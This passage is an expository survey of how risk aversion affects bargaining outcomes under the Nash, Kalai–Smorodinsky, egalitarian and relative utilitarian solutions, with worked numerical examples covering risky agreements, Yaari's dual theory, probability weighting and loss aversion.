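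Rules that compare utilities between people therefore can't be both efficient and risk sensitive. One such rule is the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same utility gain over disagreement. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation example, doubling the European Union's utility function moves the egalitarian tariff from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worse for the Union. The doubling doesn't change the Union's attitude to risk, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2.

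Whether an egalitarian rule favours a cautious person depends on how we set the units of utility. Suppose a party with utility 1 − *e*^(−*x*) is splitting a dollar with a risk-neutral opponent. If we scale both utilities to run from 0 to 1, the egalitarian solution coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the cautious party gets 44 cents. If we instead set the units so that the first tiny amount of money is worth the same to both, the cautious party gets 57 cents. Its choices among lotteries are the same in both cases, so we can't use those choices to decide which scale is right. A defender of the egalitarian rule needs some other evidence about how much each person gains.

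### The relative utilitarian solution

The relative utilitarian solution doesn't need this evidence, because it rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding the utilities together. Unlike the egalitarian rule, it is both efficient and scale-invariant, but it isn't risk sensitive.

Peitler's argument for this rule starts from the objection, described earlier, to tossing a coin for an indivisible item. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires the coin toss, as the Nash solution does. Peitler illustrates the objection by supposing that the only available randomising device sometimes destroys the item. Both rules would use the device as long as the chance of destruction was below 100%. At 99%, each person would have a 0.5% chance of getting the item. If the arbitrator simply picked someone, one of them would certainly get it.

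Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. I doubt this supports the argument much, because arbitrators may favour one side for having the better case, whereas the coin-flip example involves two people with equal claims.

Peitler turns the objection into two axioms. The rule may now select several agreements if they are equally good.

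- No benefit of randomisation: if the rule selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, that agreement must still be among the selected ones when lotteries become available.
- Convexity: if lotteries are available and the rule selects two agreements, it must also select every lottery between them.

He adds efficiency, scale invariance and a version of symmetry that allows ties. He also weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives so that it applies only when removing unselected options leaves each party's best possible result the same. The relative utilitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies all these axioms.

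The proof for two parties resembles Nash's. Suppose the best available agreements give the parties utilities of (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1), for some *x* between 0 and 1, and lotteries are unavailable. By efficiency and symmetry, the rule must select both. When lotteries become available, it must still select both and, by convexity, the whole line between them, on which the utilities add up to 1 + *x*. Any other problem with best results of 1 for each party fits under a line of this kind that just touches it. When the points outside that problem are removed, the rule selects only the points where the line touches it, which have the largest sum of utilities. Scale invariance extends the result to all other problems.

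Against a risk-neutral opponent, the rule maximises the sum *u*(*s*) + 1 − *s*, so the cautious party gets the share at which its utility curve is furthest above the straight line from 0 to 1. That share depends more on where the curve bends than on how much it bends. A party with utility *x*^0.99 is almost risk-neutral and values a coin flip for the dollar at 49.7 cents, but it gets only 37 cents, compared with 49.7 under Nash.

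Making a party more risk-averse raises its utility curve, but the point furthest above the straight line can move in either direction. In the following example, which is not from the literature, it moves in the cautious party's favour. Before the change, the party's marginal utility is 6/5 up to a share of 1/4 and 14/15 above that. The curve rises faster than the line while its slope exceeds 1, so it is furthest above the line at 1/4.

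Now replace this party with one whose marginal utility is 3/2 up to a share of 1/4, 7/6 from there to 1/2, and 2/3 above 1/2. Dividing the new slopes by the old ones gives 5/4, 5/4 and 5/7. These ratios never rise, so the new function is a concave transformation of the old one and the new party is more risk-averse. Its slope stays above 1 until a share of 1/2, so it gets half the dollar. The three rules give these shares against a risk-neutral opponent:

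| Rule | Less cautious party | More cautious party |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Nash | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.483 | 0.423 |

We can see why the rules differ so much by multiplying the more cautious party's utility by 4/5, which doesn't change its preferences. Its curve is then identical to the other party's up to 50 cents, but rises more slowly above that and reaches only 0.8 for the whole dollar. The two parties differ only in that the more cautious one cares less about the second half of the dollar.

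Under Nash, the agreement stays the same, because the parties agree on a share below 50 cents in both cases and the change affects only options they wouldn't have chosen. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the cautious party's best possible gain is smaller, so its existing share gives it a larger fraction of that gain, and it has to give some up. The relative utilitarian solution divides the party's utility by 0.8 instead of 1, so each unit counts for 25% more in the sum, which can raise the party's share.

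The same calculation shows that the relative utilitarian solution violates Kalai's condition about new options. Replacing the more cautious party with the less cautious one only adds utility pairs that favour this party, yet its share falls from 50 cents to 25.

The result doesn't depend on the rule's ties, which arise because it accepts every split between two risk-neutral parties. We can remove them by raising each party's scaled utility to the power 0.9 before adding. The modified rule always selects a single agreement, is continuous and treats the parties alike. In the example, the party's share still rises, from 30 cents to 50. The asymmetry in de Koster and colleagues' counterexample was therefore not essential to it.

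Risk aversion can also be an advantage in larger groups. When a party with square-root utility divides a dollar with risk-neutral parties, the relative utilitarian solution gives it 25 cents however many of them there are, because moving money among the risk-neutral parties leaves the sum of utilities unchanged. With nine of them, the risk-averse party gets two and a half times an equal share, while the others average about 8 cents.

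These results come from Peitler's limited definition of a rational rule, which requires the choice in each bargaining problem to fit some von Neumann–Morgenstern preference but allows that preference to differ between problems. Under the relative utilitarian solution it does differ, because the weight on each party's utility depends on the best result that party could get. If the rule also had to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in full, those weights couldn't change when a party's best option disappeared. Peitler shows that the plain sum of utilities is the only rule left if we add this requirement and drop scale invariance. That rule isn't risk sensitive either, since multiplying one party's utility by ten can cost its opponent most of the dollar.

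## When agreements are themselves risky

The theorems on the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions cover only riskless agreements, but many real agreements are risky. Two firms that start a joint venture divide profits that neither can foresee, and people who settle a dispute by drawing lots may get nothing. Roth and Rothblum show that when agreements are risky, a party's risk aversion can hurt it, help it or make no difference. It can help when an agreement might leave the party worse off than no agreement would, because a more risk-averse party needs more compensation for that risk.

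### A prize that only one party can win

Suppose two parties want a prize of 100 that they can't divide. They can agree only on a lottery, which the second party wins with probability *q* and the first with probability 1 − *q*. The first party is risk-neutral and the second has square-root utility. If both were risk-neutral, each would have a 50% chance of winning in all of the following cases.

**(a) The loser gets 0, and disagreement pays each party 25 for sure.** The first party's expected utility is 100(1 − *q*), which is 75 − 100*q* more than its 25 from disagreement. The second party's utility is 10 if it wins and 5 if there is no agreement, so its expected gain is 10*q* − 5. The Nash solution maximises

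(75 − 100*q*)(10*q* − 5).

This product is zero at *q* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5 and peaks halfway between them, at *q* = 0.625. Risk aversion has raised the second party's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%.

**(b) The loser gets 0, and both players get 0 if there is no agreement.** The product is now 100(1 − *q*) × 10*q*. It is zero at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, so it peaks halfway between, at *q* = 0.5, and risk aversion makes no difference.

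**(c) The loser gets 25, and disagreement pays 0.** The first party's expected utility is 100(1 − *q*) + 25*q* = 100 − 75*q*. The second party's is 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*. The product (100 − 75*q*)(5 + 5*q*) is zero at *q* = 4/3 and *q* = −1, so it peaks midway between them, at *q* = 1/6. Risk aversion cuts the second party's chance from 50% to about 17%.

The sign depends on how losing compares with disagreement. Rescale each party's utility so that losing is 0 and winning is 1, and write *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the utility of disagreement on this scale. The Nash solution then maximises (1 − *q* − *d*₁)(*q* − *d*₂), which gives

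*q* = (1 + *d*₂ − *d*₁) / 2.

The second party therefore does better when its *d*₂ is higher. In case (a), *d*₂ is the chance of winning that makes the party indifferent between the lottery and a sure 25. A risk-neutral party needs a 25% chance and the square-root party needs 50%. Any increase in risk aversion raises this chance, because a concave curve lies above the straight line between two of its points.

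In case (c), disagreement is worse than losing, so it lies outside the range between losing and winning. Outside that range, a concave curve lies below the straight line through those two points, so risk aversion lowers *d*₂ from −1/3 to −1. In case (b), disagreement and losing are the same outcome, so *d*₂ is 0 whatever the shape of the curve.

Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that attitudes to risk show up only in trade-offs among three or more outcomes. Each party in case (b) faces just two. Experimenters have used such games to keep differences in risk aversion from affecting the results.

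A still more cautious party, whose utility is the fourth root of its payoff, moves further in the same directions:

| Second party's utility | (a) Losing is worse than disagreement | (b) Losing is the same as disagreement | (c) Losing is better than disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| √*x* | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| *x*^(1/4) | 0.729 | 0.500 | 0 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the square-root party the same chances in cases (a) and (b), and 40% in case (c).

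In case (a), risk aversion gets the party better terms but a smaller gain. The square-root party's 62.5% chance of winning is worth as much to it as a sure 39, which is 14 more than it would have without an agreement. A risk-neutral party in its place would get only a 50% chance but would value it at 50, a gain of 25. The improvement in terms also has a limit. The Nash solution is the middle of the range of *q* that both parties accept, and the first party accepts no *q* above 0.75. A party whose utility is the fifth root of its payoff would need a 76% chance of winning, so no agreement is possible.

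### When disagreement is risky too

The formula also works if disagreement is a lottery. If disagreement in case (a) gives each party a 25% chance of 100 instead of a sure 25, then *d*₂ is 0.25 for everyone, *q* is 0.5, and the advantage disappears. If it instead gives each party a 1 in 16 chance of 400, which is still 25 on average, the square-root party's utility from disagreement drops to 1.25, so *d*₂ is 0.125 and *q* is about 0.44. Risk aversion is now a disadvantage, even though losing is still worse than the average disagreement outcome.

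The original theorem can therefore hold or fail when both agreement and disagreement are risky, depending on which is riskier. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* (Zilcha, Zhou and Safra, 1990) extended Roth and Rothblum's analysis to this case.

### Sharing the risk

In the prize example, neither party can take over the other's risk, but business partners often can. In *Sharing a Risky Cake*, Baqaee and Watt (2010) study parties who have to agree on a division before they know how much there will be to divide, though the division can depend on the amount. Baqaee and Watt show that the Nash solution keeps the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities the same whatever the amount turns out to be.

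If one party is risk-neutral, its marginal utility never changes, so the risk-averse party's can't change either, and the risk-averse party gets a fixed sum. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 50 cents or $1.50. A party with square-root utility gets 33 cents either way, just as it would if the total were certain to be a dollar. Because the risk-averse party bears none of the risk, its risk aversion is a disadvantage, as it usually is. Baqaee and Watt prove that the fixed sum shrinks as the party becomes more risk-averse.

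If both parties are risk-averse, they have to share the risk, and their risk aversion affects how much there is to gain as well as how they divide it. Li, Sun and colleagues separate these two effects in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. They use a family of utility functions for which the parties' certainty equivalents add up to the same total however they divide the proceeds, as long as they share the risk efficiently. The parties are in effect dividing a fixed sum, which is this total minus the certainty equivalents of what each would have without an agreement. When one party becomes more risk-averse, it gets a smaller part of any given sum, but the sum may also change.

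For example, suppose a venture's profits are normally distributed with a mean of one dollar and a standard deviation of two dollars, so that it loses money about 31% of the time. Without an agreement, both parties get nothing. The first party has the utility function 1 − *e*^(−*x*), with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1. The table shows what happens as the second party's coefficient rises. The second column is for a guaranteed dollar, and the others are for the venture.

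| Second party's coefficient | First party's share of a certain dollar | Sure amount worth as much to the first party as its stake in the venture | Second party's average take from the venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 cents | 44 cents | 56 cents |
| 0.25 | 46 cents | 28 cents | 64 cents |
| 1 | 50 cents | no deal | no deal |

The first party gains from its partner's risk aversion when they divide a certain dollar, as in the original theorem, but loses from it when they share the venture. A risk-neutral partner would carry all the risk without compensation. A partner with a coefficient of 0.25 carries four fifths of the risk but needs compensation for it, so the total certainty equivalent falls from a dollar to 60 cents. If the partner is as risk-averse as the first party, the total is zero and the venture isn't worth starting.

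Baqaee and Watt conjectured, but could not prove, that a party's average take always falls when the party becomes more risk-averse. In the last column it rises from 56 cents to 64, which contradicts the conjecture, at least for ventures that can lose money.

Li and colleagues show that, with exponential utility and normally distributed payoffs, a party's growing risk aversion always helps its opponent if the party's own income would vary at least as much without the agreement as with it. If its income would vary less, the opponent may gain or lose. They also show that, for their whole family of utility functions, the opponent always gains when the agreement is riskless, even if disagreement is risky.

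### Insurance and incentive pay

Some agreements, such as insurance, remove risk. Kihlstrom and Roth proved in 1982 that a risk-neutral insurer gains when its client becomes more risk-averse. Suppose a client has 100 and a 50% chance of losing all of it. A fair premium for full cover would be 50. Under the Nash solution, a client with utility *x*^(3/4) pays about 55, and a client with square-root utility pays about 63. The more risk-averse client pays more because going without insurance would be worse for them. Li and colleagues extend the result to risk-averse insurers for the family of utility functions they study.

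Incentive pay has the opposite effect, because it requires the cautious party to bear some risk. In Li and colleagues' model, a risk-neutral employer can't observe how hard an employee works. Output is the employee's effort *e* plus random noise with variance *σ*², and effort costs the employee *e*²/2. The wage consists of a fixed sum plus a fraction *α* of output. The employee chooses an effort of *α*, so a higher fraction produces more work, but it also makes the wage riskier. If the employee has exponential utility with coefficient *r*, the best fraction is

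*α* = 1 / (1 + *rσ*²),

and the total surplus is half of that.

An employer that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the whole surplus, so it always loses when the employee becomes more risk-averse. Under Nash bargaining, the two sides choose the same *α* as in that offer but use the fixed part of the wage to divide the surplus, so the employer may gain from the employee's risk aversion. If both are risk-neutral, the surplus is 0.5 and each gets 0.25. If the employee's coefficient of risk aversion rises to 1, the employer gets 0.265 without noise but only 0.129 with noise of variance 1. When the employee is only slightly risk-averse, the employer gains if the standard deviation of the noise is less than a quarter of average output.

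### When risk helps the party that bears it

The form of a contract sometimes decides who bears the risk. If workers earn a fixed salary, the firm's owner bears it, because the amount left after wages is uncertain. White finds in *Prudence in Bargaining* that a risk-averse party in the owner's position typically gets more on average than it would if the total to be divided were certain, and sometimes enough more to be better off with the risk.

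Suppose a party with square-root utility has to pay a risk-neutral party a fixed amount out of a total and keeps the rest. If the total is certain to be $1, the Nash payment is 67 cents, which leaves 33 cents. If the total is instead either 80 cents or $1.20, with equal chances, the payment falls to about 63 cents. The risk-averse party then keeps 37 cents on average, and this gamble is worth as much to it as a sure 34.3 cents, about one cent more than it keeps without the risk.

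The ratio *u*′/*u* from the proof of Nash's theorem explains why. With a risky payoff, the ratio becomes expected marginal utility divided by expected utility. Risk lowers the expected utility of a deal, so the party has less to lose if talks fail. For many utility functions, risk also raises expected marginal utility, because an extra cent is worth much more when the party ends up with little. Both changes raise the ratio, so the party holds out for more.

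Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, give White's exact condition for a small risk. The party's average receipts rise if

−*u*‴/*u*″ > −*u*′/*u*.

The right side is always negative, so this holds for any risk-averse party whose utility function has a zero or positive third derivative, *u*‴. Economists call a party with a positive *u*‴ prudent. Prudence also explains precautionary saving, in which people save more when their future income becomes less certain. White draws close parallels between precautionary saving and the bargaining result.

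The condition for being better off is stricter. If both parties' utilities are power functions and the risk is small, the party bearing the risk gains if it is the more risk-averse of the two, meaning that it would have received less than half of a riskless total. Embrey and colleagues, who also tested the theory in the laboratory, calculate that this condition is only approximate for larger risks.

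It seems odd that the more cautious party benefits from risk. In the example, the risk-neutral party could have carried the risk without being worse off, and the cautious party would get a fixed 33 cents under the contract that shares risk efficiently. But the cautious party prefers a contract that wastes part of the gains, because its stronger bargaining position under that contract more than makes up for the risk it bears.

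This doesn't make risk aversion itself an advantage. Embrey and colleagues point out that, for any given risk, a more risk-averse party still gets less if disagreement is its worst outcome. A risk-neutral party in the same position would keep 50 cents on average, compared with the cautious party's 37.

### When risk attitudes are private

These calculations all assume that the parties know each other's utility functions. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) drops part of that assumption. In one example, a smaller version of case (a), two people have to give an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. With full information, the more risk-averse person wins more often. But suppose each person's risk aversion is private, and both know only that each of them prefers a 50–50 lottery to disagreement.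 Then any rule that treats them alike and always leads to agreement has to give each a 50% chance, however risk-averse they are.

In the simplest case, one person's risk aversion gives no information about the other's. If a rule then gave better odds to people who said they were very risk-averse, everyone would say so, because the rule never leads to disagreement and exaggerating has no downside.

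Van Damme and Lang prove that when the parties always agree, a very risk-averse person can't expect a better chance of winning than a less risk-averse one. This holds even if the two people's attitudes are correlated, so that one person's report could be evidence that the other is exaggerating. Because the parties always agree, one person's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so choosing what to report is a zero-sum game. In such a game, each person can guarantee themselves a certain chance of winning, and the two guaranteed chances add up to 100%. If a very risk-averse person could expect more than a less risk-averse one, someone would get less than they could guarantee.

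The square-root party from case (a) is a boundary case of this result. It is indifferent between a 50% chance of the prize and disagreement, so it would lose all of the compensation it gets under full information.

The proof for correlated attitudes requires that there are only two parties, that every combination of attitudes is possible, and that the efficient utility pairs lie on a straight line, as they do when the parties can only choose who wins a prize. Van Damme and Lang construct exceptions with three parties and with a bent line.

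Their result also depends on agreement being certain. A rule that sometimes ends in disagreement can give more cautious people better odds, because asking for better odds then risks disagreement. Van Damme and Lang find such rules unattractive, since both people would want to renegotiate after a disagreement. I find this objection less persuasive as a prediction, because real negotiations sometimes fail even when both sides could have gained.

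The result doesn't cover the division of an ordinary dollar either. In the prize example, a party's risk aversion matters only through a single number, its utility from disagreement. When two parties divide a dollar, risk aversion also changes the relative utilities of the possible shares, and van Damme and Lang assume that both parties already know those utilities.

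## When risk attitude is separated from the value of money

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it puzzling that attitudes to risk affect the Nash solution when the agreement involves no risk, and even more puzzling that they have no effect when it is a gamble. When two cautious people divide a dollar, each gets a sure amount that depends on their attitudes to risk. If both love risk instead, with utilities of *x*² and *x*⁴, they would rather gamble for the dollar than divide it, and the Nash solution is a coin flip for all of it. It would be the same coin flip if either of them loved risk even more.

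The puzzle arises because expected utility theory uses one curve to represent both the value of money to a party and its attitude to risk. The party with square-root utility values a coin flip for the dollar at 25 cents. This may be because the second 50 cents would do less for it than the first 50, or because it values every cent equally but dislikes leaving things to chance, and the curve is the same in both cases.

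### Yaari's dual theory

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari published a theory of choice in which each extra dollar has the same value and attitude to risk comes entirely from how people weight probabilities. He called it the dual theory because it swaps the roles that money and probability play in expected utility theory.

We can find the average payoff of a gamble by going through the dollar cent by cent and adding up the probability of getting each one. Yaari's formula does the same but first passes each probability through an increasing function *g*, with *g*(0) = 0 and *g*(1) = 1:

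*U* = ∫₀¹ *g*(probability that the payoff exceeds *t*) d*t*.

If a gamble pays *b* with probability *p* and a smaller amount *a* otherwise, the formula reduces to

*U* = *a* + *g*(*p*)(*b* − *a*).

The party is sure to get *a*, so *a* counts in full, and *g* discounts only the uncertain extra. The party is risk-averse if *g* is convex and risk-loving if *g* is concave.

If *g*(*p*) = *p*², a coin flip for the dollar is worth 25 cents to Yaari's party, as it is to the party with square-root utility. The two parties agree about every gamble with a single prize. A chance *p* of winning *x*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *p*²*x* to both. They disagree when the gamble guarantees some money. A coin flip between 50 cents and a dollar is worth 62.5 cents to Yaari's party and about 73 cents to the square-root party, whose utility curve bends mostly below 50 cents.

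### Nash's solution with Yaari's parties

Volij and Winter apply the Nash solution to parties of this kind. They argue that Nash's axioms are as reasonable here as under expected utility. In particular, scale invariance has the same justification, because the zero and unit of *g* are also arbitrary.

If both parties are risk-averse, neither values any lottery at more than its average payoff. The average payoffs can't add up to more than a dollar, so the two utilities can't add up to more than 1. The parties can reach every pair that adds up to 1 by dividing the dollar without a lottery. The utility set is therefore the same triangle as for two risk-neutral parties, and each party gets 50 cents, however risk-averse either of them is.

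If both parties love risk, they value a lottery at more than its average payoff. Among lotteries with the same average, they like best the one that pays all or nothing, so they agree to gamble for the whole dollar and bargain only over the odds. Write *p* for one party's chance of winning, *f* for its weighting function and *g* for its opponent's. The Nash solution maximises

*f*(*p*) × *g*(1 − *p*).

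This is the formula for dividing a dollar under expected utility, with chances of winning in place of shares. The classical proof therefore still applies, and the party with the more concave function gets a smaller chance of winning. Here, though, that is the more *risk-loving* party. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a party with *f*(*p*) = √*p* wins a third of the time, and a party with *f*(*p*) = *p*^(1/4), which is more risk-loving, wins a fifth of the time.

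Volij and Winter describe their results as a reversal of the classical theorem, which is accurate for risk-lovers. For two cautious parties, the case the classical theorem addresses, the effect of risk attitude disappears rather than reverses.

### What it costs to hold out

The results also depend on how the parties bargain. Volij and Winter compare two versions of the alternating-offers game, in which the parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts.

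In one version, the parties are impatient, and each round of delay multiplies their utility by a discount factor, such as 0.9. Yaari's party values sure amounts of money at face value, so whatever its attitude to risk, waiting a round for a dollar costs it 10 cents, as it would a risk-neutral party. If both parties have this discount factor, whoever proposes first offers the other party 47 cents of the dollar, and the offer approaches 50 cents as the delay between rounds shrinks.

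In the other version, neither party minds waiting, but each refusal carries a 10% chance that talks collapse and both get nothing. With *g*(*p*) = *p*², a 90% chance of a dollar is worth 81 cents to the cautious party and 90 cents to a risk-neutral one. Refusing an offer therefore costs the cautious party nearly twice as much, which weakens its position.

The table gives the share that each kind of cautious party gets against a risk-neutral opponent when the cost of each refusal is very small:

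| What a refusal costs | Square-root utility | Yaari's theory with *g*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of breakdown | 33 cents | 33 cents |
| Delay | 33 cents | 50 cents |

The two parties do equally badly when refusal risks a breakdown, because holding out is then a gamble with a single prize, and they value such gambles identically. *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility* (Volij, 2002) proves more generally that, in this version of the game, we can't tell from people's play whether they maximise expected utility, as long as they stick to their earlier plans.

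The square-root party also gets only 33 cents in the version with delay, where there is no risk. Losing 10% of its utility is as bad for this party as losing 19% of its money, so its utility curve has an effect similar to impatience.

### Nash's solution without utility numbers

Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, build the risk of breakdown into the definition of the solution. They start from the physical agreements and each party's preferences among lotteries, without utility numbers. An agreement *y* is a solution if the following holds for every alternative *x* and probability *p*: if one party prefers *x* with probability *p* (and otherwise no deal) to *y* for sure, then the other party finds *y* with probability *p* at least as good as *x* for sure. In other words, whenever one side would risk a breakdown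 to replace *y* with something it likes better, the other would run the same risk to keep *y*.

In the running example, if the split is even, the neutral party would accept up to a 25% risk of breakdown to get 67 cents. The cautious party, which has square-root utility, would accept only about an 18% risk to keep its 50 cents rather than drop to 33. The neutral party can therefore insist on 67 cents at a 20% risk of breakdown, and the cautious party would rather give in. Once the split is 67 and 33 cents, no such demand works. If the neutral party asks for 75 cents, it will accept at most an 11% risk, while the cautious party will accept up to 13% to resist.

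For expected utility maximisers, the agreement that passes this test always has the largest product of utility gains. The test may also explain why risk aversion matters even when the agreement itself is certain, since the threats that support the agreement are gambles. Volij and Winter object to explanations of this kind because Nash's model doesn't include a chance of breakdown. Their objection is weaker against Rubinstein and colleagues, whose model does include one.

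With preferences like Yaari's, however, the test and the product come apart. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, consider two parties with linear value for money and weighting functions *p*^*α*₁ and *p*^*α*₂, where both exponents are above 1. The product of their utilities is largest at an even split. The test of Rubinstein and colleagues instead selects the division that maximises

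*x*₁^(1/*α*₁) × *x*₂^(1/*α*₂),

so the more risk-averse party gets less. Dagan and colleagues then rewrite the test with waiting in place of risk. If one party would rather wait a month for *x* than take *y* now, the other must be willing to wait a month for *y* rather than accept *x* now. This brings back the even split.

There are thus two ways to extend Nash's solution beyond expected utility, and neither is uniquely the Nash solution. Each matches one version of the alternating-offers game. Which one fits a negotiation depends on whether the parties fear collapse or delay more. For example, a union might fear collapse more if its strike could close the factory for good, and delay more if the strike would only postpone a pay rise.

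### Attitudes to small risks

Most theories that depart from expected utility allow both curves to bend. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, study parties who value a chance *p* of receiving *x*, and otherwise nothing, at *w*(*p*)*u*(*x*). Here *u* is the value of money, with *u*(0) = 0, and *w* is the weight the party gives to the probability. They show that the solution of Rubinstein and colleagues maximises

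*u*₁(*x*₁)^*w*₂′(1) × *u*₂(*x*₂)^*w*₁′(1).

Each party's exponent is the slope of its *opponent's* weighting function at certainty. A steeper slope means a small departure from certainty bothers a party more, which strengthens its opponent. Nobody would risk much to gain one more cent, so only tiny risks matter, and the rest of the weighting function doesn't affect the outcome.

A party can therefore dislike coin flips less than another and still get the same share. The economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion uses the weighting function

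*w*(*p*) = *p* / (1 + (1 − *p*)*β*),

whose slope at certainty is 1 + *β*. If *β* is 1 and money has constant value, a coin flip for the dollar is worth 33 cents, compared with 25 cents for the party with *w*(*p*) = *p*². But both functions have a slope of 2 at certainty, so both parties get 33 cents against a risk-neutral opponent.

Houba and colleagues cite many experiments in which people's weighting functions are steep near both 0 and 1. Someone with such a function may buy lottery tickets and still be a weak bargainer, because their taste for long shots does not affect how they weigh a small risk of losing a deal.

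Under the formula, the two sources of caution together lower a party's share more than either does alone. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a party with both square-root utility and a slope of 2 gets 20 cents, while a party with only one of them gets 33.

### When the two kinds of caution work in opposite directions

If the parties can agree on lotteries, a party's dislike of risk can help it, while a diminishing value of additional money hurts it. *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems* (Peters and Köbberling, 2000) distinguishes utility risk aversion, which comes from a concave value of money, from probabilistic risk aversion, which comes from a convex weighting function. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party benefits when its opponent has more utility risk aversion or less probabilistic risk aversion.

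This is because, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, a more concave value of money raises a party's utility curve and so enlarges the set of reachable utility pairs. A more convex weighting function lowers the value the party places on lotteries, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Under a rule that never hurts anyone when the set grows, the opponent gains from the growth and loses from any shrinkage. A review of the published version, *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (2003), describes the second effect more plainly: an opponent who dislikes uncertain prospects may insist on better odds.

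For example, suppose a risk-loving party with Yaari's preferences and *f*(*p*) = √*p* gambles for the dollar against a risk-neutral opponent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it a 38% chance of winning. If it became risk-neutral, its prospects would be worth 50 cents, and its opponent's would drop from 62 cents to 50.

The effect of risk aversion is less consistent under the Nash solution. Volij and Winter report that Safra and Zilcha (1993), in *Bargaining Solutions without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, found no fixed direction for this effect across a wide family of preferences and gave an example in which a party loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

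*Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (Driesen, Lombardi and Peters, 2016) contains a simple example of such a loss. In a weather version of it, Ann and Bob can make the division of a dollar depend on whether it rains tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and Bob thinks it is 25%. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives Ann the whole dollar if it rains and Bob the whole dollar if it stays dry.

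If Ann is more risk-averse, with utility that rises at a rate of 3/2 up to a third of the dollar and 3/4 after that, she still gets the whole dollar if it rains, but she also gets 17 cents if it stays dry. Her greater risk aversion helps her at Bob's expense. The old agreement gave her nothing in dry weather, and its expected utility to her is still one half. But a cent in dry weather is now worth 50% more to her than before, so she has a stronger reason to hold out.

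In this example, both people maximise expected utility and neither can end up worse off than with no deal. Under Roth and Rothblum's conditions, risk aversion would not help Ann. This example differs because she and Bob disagree about the chance of rain, so they choose a risky agreement even though a riskless one is available.

Driesen and colleagues also study uncertainty aversion, a dislike of situations where the probabilities are unclear. A party's uncertainty aversion hurts its opponents under bargaining rules that never make anyone worse off when the set of possible agreements grows, but it can help them under the Nash solution.

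### Loss aversion

People also tend to judge outcomes against a reference point and to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. This loss aversion puts a kink in the value of money at the reference point. Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, finds that a party that becomes more loss-averse does worse, as it would if it became more risk-averse.

How much worse a loss-averse party does depends on its reference point. Suppose a party counts each cent below its reference point double and is otherwise risk-neutral, as is its opponent. If its reference point is fixed at 25 cents, the Nash solution gives it 37.5 cents. It gets an even split if its reference point is 50 cents or more, because every cent from zero to 50 then counts double, which only changes the unit of utility over that range.

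Reference points may also come from the bargaining itself, since people get used to what they expect to receive. The outcome must then be a division that the Nash solution still selects when both parties treat it as their reference point. For the party in this example, any share from 33 to 50 cents meets this condition. Someone who expects 33 cents will settle for 33, because getting more would count only as a gain, while losing the deal would count as a loss. Shalev adds conditions to single out one outcome.

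An even split is always among the self-consistent outcomes in this example. Peters (2021), in *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, reports a general version of this result from Shalev's 2002 paper. If the parties take the original Nash agreement as their reference point, and each marks down losses at a constant rate, the agreement doesn't change. Peters then considers a rate that isn't constant. In his example, two risk-neutral parties expect 50 cents each, but one of them counts each cent of loss below 25 cents five times. Deals between 25 and 50 cents seem no worse to this party than before, but having no deal seems far worse, so its share falls to 25 cents.

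Peters shows that the Nash agreement stays the same if dread of breakdown lowers both parties' utilities at disagreement in proportion to their original gains. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A party is therefore weakened by a dread of breakdown that is out of proportion to its dislike of a slightly worse deal, not by a dislike of losses as such.

### Dividing the disadvantage between the two causes

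In the running example, the cautious party gets 33 cents instead of 50. Three quite different people could be in its position, and all of them would value every single-prize gamble in the same way:

| Value of money | Weight on probability | Share if refusal risks breakdown | Share if refusal means delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | *p* | 33 cents | 33 cents |
| *x*^0.71 | *p*^1.41 | 33 cents | 41 cents |
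| *x* | *p*² | 33 cents | 50 cents |

The person in the top row has a 17-cent disadvantage entirely because of the falling value of money, and it remains in both kinds of negotiation. The person in the bottom row has the same disadvantage entirely because of a dislike of risk, and it disappears when refusal brings only delay. The person in the middle row loses about 9 cents because of the falling value of money and another 8 because of a dislike of risk.

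The falling value of each extra dollar therefore explains the part of the classical result that holds without a risk of breakdown. A dislike of risk adds to the disadvantage when holding out could destroy the deal. Volij and Winter leave the question of which theory describes real bargainers to experiments, but they note that a strict deadline makes a negotiation resemble the game with breakdown, where the more cautious party gets less under both theories.

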